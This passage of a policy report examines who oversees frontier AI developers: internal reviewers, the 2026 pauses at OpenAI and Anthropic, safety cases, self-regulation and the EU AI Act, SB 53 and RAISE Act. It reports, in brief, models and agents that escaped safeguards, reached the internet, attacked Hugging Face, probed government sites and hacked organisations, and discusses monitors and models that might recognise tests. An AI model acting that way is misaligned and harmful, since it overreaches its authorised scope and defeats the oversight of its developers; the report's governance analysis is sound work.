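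The table compares the main reviewers. "Not stated" means that the company's framework or the reported terms do not address the point.

| Reviewer | Who appoints it | Who can overrule or remove it | What it covers | Are its objections published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Officer, Anthropic | Not stated | Not stated; the officer is an employee | Development, internal deployment and release | No duty to publish |
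| Board, Anthropic | The trust elects the majority; other shareholders, led by the founders, elect the rest | Those who elect each director | Risk Reports, usually after the decision | No duty to publish |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic | The trustees elect their successors | Management can proceed without it, except in marginal-risk cases | Briefings on training, tests and risks | It can request a public outside review |
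| Outside reviewer of a Risk Report, Anthropic | Anthropic, with the trust's approval | Anthropic can disregard its advice | Released models and the riskiest internal ones | Yes, apart from confidential details |
| Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI | OpenAI's leadership | The chief executive or a delegate | Deployment, and development at the Critical level | No duty to publish |
| Safety and Security Committee, OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation's board | The Foundation's board | Safety practices generally; its stated power to halt covers release | No duty to publish |
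| Governance bodies, Google DeepMind | Google | Google's management | General release and some large-scale internal deployment | No duty to publish |

### Five times a company stopped in 2026

These arrangements could all be formalities, but in the second half of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each halted or postponed valuable work.

Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. The paused training was meant to prepare its latest models for deployment. The pause followed an attack by the company's own agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Outsiders could confirm the attack because Hugging Face had detected it independently, but they had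 no comparable way to confirm that the training had stopped. OpenAI decided when to restart it.

In September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Business Standard attributes the pause to an internal model that bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet, while the Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), connects it to agents that had probed government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. It later said that the pause had hurt it competitively, which is plausible but difficult for outsiders to measure.

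On 28 September news broke that OpenAI had also stopped the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns*, OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This is probably the best evidence that internal review works, because the people closest to the model objected and the company gave up a product launch. Customers can see that the model is not on sale, but not whether OpenAI's staff still use it or what test it would have to pass before the company reconsidered.

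Anthropic made a smaller pause in the summer of 2026. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, says the company paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, for several weeks. It also halted outside cyber evaluations. A month earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations. KTVU says Anthropic discovered this while reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. Anthropic decided when the environments were safe enough to use again, and outsiders had only its account of the pause.

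The delay to pretraining was different because no accident prompted it. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Dario Amodei attributed the decision to a higher standard of safety, not a specific incident. He called a six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic itself will decide when to begin pretraining.

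Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had listed the delay as a business risk in its prospectus of 26 October, five weeks before Amodei's essay presented it as an example to the industry. That disclosure is the best evidence outsiders have that the delay is real. The cost of the delay is harder to estimate. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay, or even that they thought it would cost little.

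These five decisions are good evidence that a developer will sometimes act on bad news from its own staff. At least two came after models had already escaped their limits, so they are weaker examples of prevention. The shelved release and the pretraining delay are better examples, because the company acted before the first model reached customers and before the second existed.

The five announced stops are weak evidence that a reviewer can stop an unwilling chief executive. Public accounts attribute the decisions to the companies or to Amodei, and none describes a board, trust or committee overruling management. We also hear mainly about the objections that succeeded, so the five stops could have come from 6 serious objections or from 60. If OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended against a training run and the chief executive went ahead, the company's framework would not require it to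 tell anyone outside.

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within days Altman was back and three of the four directors who had removed him were gone. The episode shows that a board with the legal power to dismiss a chief executive may be unable to make the dismissal last if employees and investors side with him, although the comparison is imperfect because the dispute was not a formal review of a model. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing its trust, told TheWrap that she could imagine a similar crisis at Anthropic.

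### Safety cases before training

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to have a safety case before they continue frontier training. A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. It divides this claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, so a critic can identify any step that fails.

Anthropic's August Risk Report has much the same form. Its argument about misaligned models rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company has considered the right threats. The report then lists ways the argument might be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Claude also reviewed the risk assessment, which might catch errors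 but is not really an independent review.

That report assesses models that already exist. A safety case for training has to cover a model whose abilities will change during the run, so it would work better as a series of short permissions than as one approval at the start. In the running case, the research manager might ask to train the successor for another two weeks. His main claim would be that the company can detect and stop dangerous behaviour during that time. To support it, he might show that:

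- the latest saved copy of the model failed every attempt to leave its isolated machines;
- monitors caught 19 of 20 planted faults;
- engineers halted a practice run within five minutes;
- the model is unlikely to gain abilities in two weeks that would invalidate these tests.

The last claim is the weakest, because nobody can reliably predict what further training will produce. A reviewer could reject the two-week request for that reason but allow three more days, followed by new tests. She might also ask which of the twenty faults the monitor missed. If it was an attempt to disable the monitor, the 95% detection rate would be much less reassuring.

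The main advantage of a safety-case rule is that training stops unless someone can justify continuing, whereas an ordinary review tends to let it continue unless someone finds a strong enough reason to stop it. Because uncertainty would now delay their own project, managers should have a reason to pay for good tests in advance.

A requirement to write a safety case has little effect unless someone can reject the case. Under present arrangements, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer would judge their own company's case. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group would presumably advise and the chief executive would decide. Google DeepMind already sends safety cases to a body within Google. According to Anthropic's policy, the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must make such a case and which cases are adequate.

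Older industries show why it matters who judges safety. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to submit a safety case to a government regulator. An installation may not operate until the regulator accepts its safety case.

The Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod aircraft, but one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and 14 people died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the contractor and the defence ministry had treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An independent adviser was also involved but did not do its job properly. A frontier developer that already believes its next model is safe could easily make the same mistake, and hiring an outside reviewer would not be enough to prevent it.

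### What insiders do better

A developer would need good internal review even if it had an outside judge. Its researchers see a model's behaviour first and know which results look wrong. They can also consult the training data, the failed experiments and the colleague who wrote the monitor. An outsider may need weeks to learn what a member of the team could explain in one conversation. METR's review of Anthropic's research lasted from 12 August to 29 October, according to Tech Trenches. If a model begins to disable its monitors, someone inside the company has to stop it the same day.

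Internal review is also useful where no law applies. Managers can cancel an experiment because it seems unwise, without proving that it breaks a rule or that a catastrophe is likely. Anthropic did not need a specific incident to delay its pretraining, whereas a government would normally have to justify imposing a delay on a company.

But these advantages depend on the company wanting the review to succeed. If it does not, it can change the reviewer. OpenAI's leadership, for example, can decline to reappoint a critic to the Safety Advisory Group when her year ends, and the other members could notice this even though nobody dismissed her.

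The company can also change the rule. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and one of them withdrew its pledge to pause. Some later changes strengthened review, including by giving the trust new powers. The board must approve each version after consulting the trust, and Anthropic publishes the changes, so management cannot rewrite the policy alone or in secret. But neither the trust nor anyone outside the company can veto the changes.

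Finally, the company can control the outcome without changing the reviewer or the rule, because it decides when the rule's condition has been met. OpenAI's September pause was to last until OpenAI was confident in its safeguards, and Anthropic's delay lasts until Anthropic is satisfied. Both companies may judge this honestly, but if competitors are gaining on them, they will have strong reasons to feel confident sooner.

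## Can a developer define human control for itself?

Anthropic and OpenAI write their own safety rules and mostly decide for themselves whether they have followed them. This power combines three acts, though critics and defenders tend to treat it as one. The first is proposing a definition of control and, later, changes to it. The second is applying the definition to a particular model, which usually means deciding what its words cover. The third is judging whether the company complied.

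In the running case, the company might propose a rule that a model may help build its successor only while researchers can follow the successor's reasoning. The research manager applies the rule when he decides that following 70% of a sample of reasoning steps is enough. Judging compliance means finding out whether he went ahead at 62%, or reached 70% by choosing easier samples. A developer might be the best candidate for one of these three jobs and the worst for another.

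### The case for letting developers decide

The people who train a model are the first to learn what it can do, and they know which measurements to trust. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls pretraining loss (perplexity in another form) an excellent research tool but points out that it takes no account of reinforcement learning. A legal limit on loss alone would therefore miss much of what makes a model useful for research. Kaplan could also test the measure on Anthropic's own figures, which he published in response to OpenAI's.

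The science changes quickly too. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, because the most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. In the February 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic says it still cannot specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. A law that listed specific evaluations or safeguards could be out of date before it took effect.

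Voluntary rules can also spread without a law. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. He gives no figures, but there is at least one visible example. After Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI made the same promise. The blogger thezvi praises both commitments in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, though he thinks the access has fallen short of what the companies promised. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei also argues that companies should set standards while legislators work, because AI moves faster than lawmaking.

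### When companies can write their own rules

Governments have let companies write their own safety rules in other industries, and two theories describe when this works. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out the stricter one, enforced self-regulation, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Under this model, the law requires each company to write rules suited to its own operations. Outside groups can comment on the rules before a public agency approves them or sends them back. Once the rules are approved, violating them is illegal. The company employs its own inspectors, and the head inspector must tell the agency whenever management overrules them.

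Letting a developer write its own rules for human control requires an agency that can reject a weak draft, company inspectors who can stand up to management, and penalties that can escalate from a warning to the loss of a licence. Ayres and Braithwaite expected some companies to draft rules that would help them evade the purpose of the law, and they accepted that no company's inspectors would ever be fully independent.

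Cary Coglianese and David Lazer describe a looser approach in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). The government requires a company to plan for its risks but leaves the choice of measures largely to the company. A food plant, for example, must identify where contamination could occur, set limits at those points, monitor them and keep records. Coglianese and Lazer recommend this approach when companies differ too much for one set of technical instructions and when the government cannot simply set a target because the result it wants is hard to measure. The government must still be able to tell a serious plan from a sham, and companies need a reason to carry the plan out, either self-interest or fear of enforcement. There is some evidence that the approach can work. Lori Bennear found in 2007 that American factories subject to planning requirements for toxic chemicals reduced their releases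 more than other factories did.

Frontier AI meets the conditions about knowledge fairly well, because developers use different methods and nobody can measure the risk of losing control of a future model the way an inspector measures bacteria in milk. It meets the conditions about enforcement poorly. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary, no agency approved it, and it does not require the Responsible Scaling Officer to tell a regulator about a disagreement with the chief executive. A food plant learns of its mistakes when customers fall ill, but a developer whose rules are meant to prevent a rare disaster could go years without one and still not know whether the rules work.

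### Interests and evidence

A frontier developer makes money from finished models, so it usually has a financial incentive to read its own rules loosely. This is a problem even if everyone involved is honest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei believes what he writes but argues that he puts his commercial ambitions first. As evidence, Karpf notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public. He thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company would revise them if they got in its way. Karpf therefore objects to company leaders setting the pace of AI. Amodei had cited bank supervisors as a precedent for evaluators inside AI companies, but Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors only because the government requires it.

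Amodei can point to decisions that put his company at a disadvantage. According to Tech Trenches, he wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. Karpf also overstates Amodei's faith in self-regulation, at least as it has stood since November, when Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". But Karpf's main objection still holds, because accepting a disadvantage once does not oblige a company to do so again.

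A standard is also hard to trust when its author controls the evidence. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei's remark about Anthropic's long risk reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In February, for example, Anthropic set itself the safety goal of building an in-house method for finding ways around its safeguards that would do at least as well as the outsiders it rewards for finding them. It planned to judge success in its own report. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives 6 October as the completion date, almost three months ahead of schedule. The claim may well be true, and publishing the goal beforehand was useful, but Anthropic chose the goal, did the work and judged the result itself.

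### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company, in words quoted by PC Gamer, to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" whenever its safety procedures could not keep up with its scaling. When Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, it said it was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

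Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this with conditional promises. Anthropic will delay if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay will last until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

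Neither promise covers what is probably the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Tech Trenches made a similar complaint about an Anthropic pledge in June, which applied only if every rival also slowed down.

Anthropic gives competition as its main reason. It says that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would no longer be able to do safety research. The company had also found fixed lists of safeguards too rigid. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

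The argument about competitors is serious, since a pause by one company might achieve very little. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023, and it conceded in 2026 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It withdrew the pledge before that situation could test it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely see this as a broken commitment. Anthropic had always kept the right to amend its policy, and it did so openly, which is better than keeping the old wording and quietly interpreting it more loosely. Still, outsiders wanted the pledge mainly for times of commercial pressure, which is the reason the company gave for dropping it.

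The replacement is also difficult to apply. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. In November METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed around 80% of the speed-up to the company's own use of AI. In a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

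Someone else could read the same estimate differently. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier level, just short of double. But if progress had already sped up by 2024, a comparison with 2018 to 2024 would give a larger number. Someone could make either reading in good faith, and under the policy Anthropic chooses between them. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on how the company measures up to its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

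### Fourteen days, except for safety work

Anthropic's trial rule keeps a new frontier model out of capability research for 14 days but exempts work on alignment, security and safety. A researcher who used the model on day five to make its successor better at mathematics would clearly break the rule.

Suppose instead that she asks the model why the successor cheats on programming tests. The model finds that the tests reward code that only looks correct, and fixes them. The successor becomes more honest but also a better programmer, because it now has to write code that works. She could truthfully record the job as safety research, although a competitor could also be right to call it capability research.

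Anthropic might do better to draw the line by which parts of the successor a job changes than by the job's purpose or effect. During the 14 days, the new model could examine the successor but not change its training data, code or rewards for any reason. This would delay some useful repairs, but an assessor could check it from the computer logs without having to decide what the researcher intended. Almost any researcher can give a safety reason for improving a test, so a rule about purpose would be easy to satisfy. A rule about effect would come too late, because nobody knows the effect until the successor has trained.

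For now Anthropic itself decides what counts as human control. Amodei has suggested that an evaluator could judge this, but Tech Trenches found no commitment that anyone would check the 14 days, record which jobs used the new model or publish the record.

Figures that Anthropic already collects could help. According to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, safety work took up about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research in one week of July, and about 12% of the power it used for AI-driven research. If the amount of safety work tripled during each wait and fell back afterwards, outsiders would have reason to suspect that the company was relabelling capability research. This would not prove it, because staff might sensibly save safety projects for a fortnight when the newest model could do nothing else.

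Amodei calls the rule an experiment, and Anthropic may lengthen the wait. A company can reasonably use a trial to find out where a definition causes trouble before anyone puts it into law. But outsiders cannot tell from the trial whether the company kept to the rule.

### Who says that Claude "leads"?

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research at AL4 in August 2026 and more than 90% at AL3 or above. It found no area at AL5.

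Anthropic's own models produced the ratings. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that the company drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other internal documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then examined how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the rating.

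Using a separate model is better than letting one model grade its own findings, but two versions of Claude could easily make the same mistakes. Claude might overrate its own contribution or miss work that people did but didn't write down. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

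The scale separates AL4 from AL5 by whether a person is still supervising, so the rater has to know what counts as supervision. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a human reviewer. Researchers also supervise their own agents, so the agents receive more human attention than those 50 reviews. But if that attention declined each month, someone would have to decide when a task had stopped being supervised, and at present a Claude model would make that decision.

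An outside group could repeat the ratings on a sample of tasks, and Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to have evaluators from several organisations monitor such figures. The public might see little of the underlying evidence, however. In an earlier outside study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the researchers could share their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but he defends the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster. That is a good reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but a less convincing reason to keep it from an official bound to confidentiality.

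### OpenAI's reading of its own framework

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, a California law that makes large developers publish a safety framework and follow it. The complaint was about GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI treated as "High" risk in cybersecurity. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

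OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a task alone for a long time. It also called its wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report published with the model, the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*. OpenAI also wrote in that report that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level.

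OpenAI's strongest point is that it chose the High label as a precaution. If every cautious label brought legal trouble, companies would wait for definitive evidence before using one. It is also quite possible that OpenAI's staff always meant what the company now says they meant.

Even so, OpenAI published its clarification together with the model that needed it. A company that discovers an ambiguity in its own rule can clear it up before deciding anything, or follow the stricter reading until it has done so. In contract law, courts often read an unclear term against the party that drafted it, because that party had the chance to write more clearly. On that approach, the Midas Project would have the better case. But SB 53 imposes penalties, and courts can be reluctant to punish someone for breaking a rule whose meaning was unclear.

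No ruling or penalty appears to have followed, so nobody with authority has said which reading is right. A similar argument began in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Two critics told Fortune (2026) that the model involved seemed to meet OpenAI's definition of "Critical", the highest level in its framework. Here too, the answer depended on how OpenAI interpreted that definition.

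SB 53 holds a company to its promises, but no agency can reject weak promises first, as one could under Ayres and Braithwaite's model. Companies therefore benefit from drafting their promises carefully. Anthropic keeps its voluntary policy separate from the compliance framework it wrote for the law. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI calls the compliance framework weaker and says it contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, California can enforce the weaker document but not the stronger one.

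### Which of the three acts can a developer keep?

| Case | Who wrote the standard | Who applies it | Who judges compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge to pause and its replacement | Anthropic | Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic; an outside firm checks procedure about once a year |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic | Anthropic | No outside judge announced |
| R&D Automation Index | Epoch AI wrote the scale, Anthropic the method | Claude models | Anthropic; outside evaluators planned |
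| Safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | OpenAI | California could; no finding known |

A developer can safely propose a definition if someone else can reject it. A draft federal bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, which leaked in October, shows why a second party is needed. Under the draft, Tech Trenches reports, only the Commerce Department could ask a court to stop a model, and it would have to show an imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. About six weeks later, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, publicly proposed an agency with its own power to block dangerous models. Legislators can choose either version or reject both, but nobody outside Anthropic has that choice over the company's own policy.

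The right to propose changes needs a further limit, because a developer that can amend a rule at any time can change it whenever it would otherwise break it. If the research manager's model scores 62% against a threshold of 70%, the company may have good arguments for a threshold of 60%. But it should have to convince an outside body, or apply the new threshold only to the next model.

The developer has to be the first to apply the standard, because an engineer whose training run goes wrong at night cannot wait for a regulator to interpret the rule. But a series of convenient interpretations could gradually replace the rule. Medical researchers guard against a similar temptation by registering what they will measure before a trial begins, so that others can see if they switch to a more flattering result. A developer could likewise publish its reading of an unclear rule before it has a model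 whose release depends on the answer, and accept correction afterwards.

A developer should check its own work, but it should not be the final judge of whether it complies with the standard. If it were, it could decide that the standard permits anything it does. Outside judges should be given access and time because they know less about the system than the developer does. That gap is the usual objection to outside judgment, but courts judge surgeons and engineers with the help of experts. The developer should not choose its own judge either. The Decoder reports that Anthropic itself has proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to stop developers from picking the most lenient one.

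The companies have largely conceded this. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that transparency alone is no longer sufficient and proposes that developers answer to a government agency with authority to act on their test results. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. The companies have an interest in saying so, since a law would also bind their competitors, but that does not make their promises any more reliable without a law.

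Until there is such a law, a developer could sign a contract that gives up part of its power to judge itself. In the running case, the company could file the 70% threshold and the sample of reasoning steps with an outside assessor before training began, and agree that the assessor would publish the score. The research manager could still go ahead at 62%, but he could not claim afterwards that the rule had always allowed it.

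## What can outside bodies see, test or stop today?

An assessor who publishes a bad score embarrasses the research manager but can't stop him. Only a legal power can do that, and the laws in force at the end of 2026 give outside bodies very different powers. From weakest to strongest, they are:

- **Receive documents.** The developer hands over or publishes what the law lists, in its own words.
- **Demand information.** The outside body chooses the questions, and the developer has to answer them.
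- **Test.** The body's own staff or experts run the model.
- **Publish findings.** The body can tell the public what it found without asking the developer.
- **Impose conditions.** The developer may continue only with certain safeguards or limits.
- **Block.** The developer may not continue.

An outside body can have one of these powers without having the weaker ones. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models but cannot require a company to answer its questions. Developers can withdraw their consent, so powers that depend on it are less secure than powers granted by law.

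### Europe's powers over general-purpose models

The European Commission has the broadest powers. Its AI Office began enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that the office can request technical documents, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines. Providers of the most advanced models must address several risks of large-scale harm, including "loss of control".

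The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the information it has gathered is insufficient. The office may also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), testers may get access to source code, model weights and everything the provider's employees can use. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would record the testers' activity. When it appoints an outside expert, it has to consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. In principle, this expert would see far more than the safety lead in the running case, who might receive only a summary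 from the research manager's team.

The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request that a provider reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider can be fined for ignoring the request, refusing access or giving misleading information, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which would be €1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of €50 billion. Even so, a company might decide that a few months' lead over its competitors was worth more.

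The Commission must give a provider at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings before it imposes a fine. But if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. To do so, it needs only a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the act, meaning that the evidence looks sufficient at first sight. The order would apply to the European market, so the company could still sell the model elsewhere.

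So far the Commission has mainly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

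Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, later confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests. By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it wanted to know how many safety incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

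No evaluation, market restriction or fine under these powers appears to have become public by early December. Four months is a short time for a regulator, and in September the Commission was still building its own secure environments for testing models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers ask the Commission to use all its powers, up to market removal and fines. They point out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Verification seems the more urgent request, because the Commission could hardly defend a market removal in court if its evidence came only from the company.

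### Does the AI Act cover a model nobody can buy?

Virkkunen told reporters that companies should not put a system on the market if they call it very dangerous. This is sensible advice, but it covers only release, so a company could follow it and still use the system internally for a year.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the act covers internal use. The main argument against coverage is that most of the act's rules start to apply when a provider places a model on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model on artificialintelligenceact.eu excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The act also exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development, as well as research and testing before a model goes on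 the market or into service.

Under the EU AI Act, a provider can put an AI system "into service" by supplying it for its own use. The act can also apply when people in the EU use a system's output, even if the system runs elsewhere. A company would have some difficulty claiming the exemption for models whose *sole* purpose is scientific research if it uses the model to write code for next year's commercial product. But the own-use rule refers to use in the Union, so a laboratory in San Francisco could argue that the rule doesn't cover its AI research assistant.

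The answer matters because developers can use a model internally for a long time before releasing it. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release. If the act's obligations begin only when a model goes on the market, the Commission could have missed that whole period.

The European Commission might already know about an unreleased model. A provider must notify it within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will pass 10²⁵ computing operations, and the provider may learn this before training ends. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. The Commission can therefore ask a company that already sells models in Europe how it manages that risk. It is much less clear whether the Commission could tell the company to stop using an unreleased model.

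### What California means by "no meaningful human oversight"

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, mostly requires AI developers to publish documents and file reports. Its strictest duties fall on large frontier developers, which train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The Midas Project based its complaint against OpenAI on the duty to follow a published framework.

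The law also contains a phrase very close to "meaningful human control". As reproduced by Counsel Stack, it defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
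- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The quoted words describe one kind of event, and the developer has to assess and manage the risk that it will happen. That duty does not require people to supervise AI, so the developer could let 1,000 agents work unsupervised overnight and still comply, provided that it followed its published framework and met its reporting duties. Nobody outside the company has to approve the framework or the decision to let the agents run unsupervised.

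The law's definitions do not explain "meaningful". Suppose an AI agent attacks a hospital network while a researcher is supposed to be watching 200 such agents. The developer might argue that the attack falls outside the second item because the researcher was supervising. A prosecutor would reply that nobody can supervise 200 agents, and might add that the agent had evaded its developer's control, which is the third item. The ambiguity matters less because the law does not depend on the second item alone.

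SB 53 does cover internal use. It requires large developers to address "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use" of their frontier models (quoted in Pistillo). They must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The office therefore learns something about internal deployment that the public does not, but only through each company's summary of its own assessment. The law gives the office no power to run the model or hold it back.

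Employees are another source of information. SB 53 protects staff who work on these risks if they report certain dangers to the authorities, and the EU has a confidential tool for whistleblowers. A researcher could tell an official what a summary leaves out, but she would risk her friendships and possibly her career.

### New York's version and the question of auditors

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers had to start registering in November 2026, according to WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). The act resembles SB 53 but gives developers less time to report safety incidents. They must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened. The act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million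 for later ones.

The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, although the developer would have been the first to judge what was unreasonable. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the act closer to California's.

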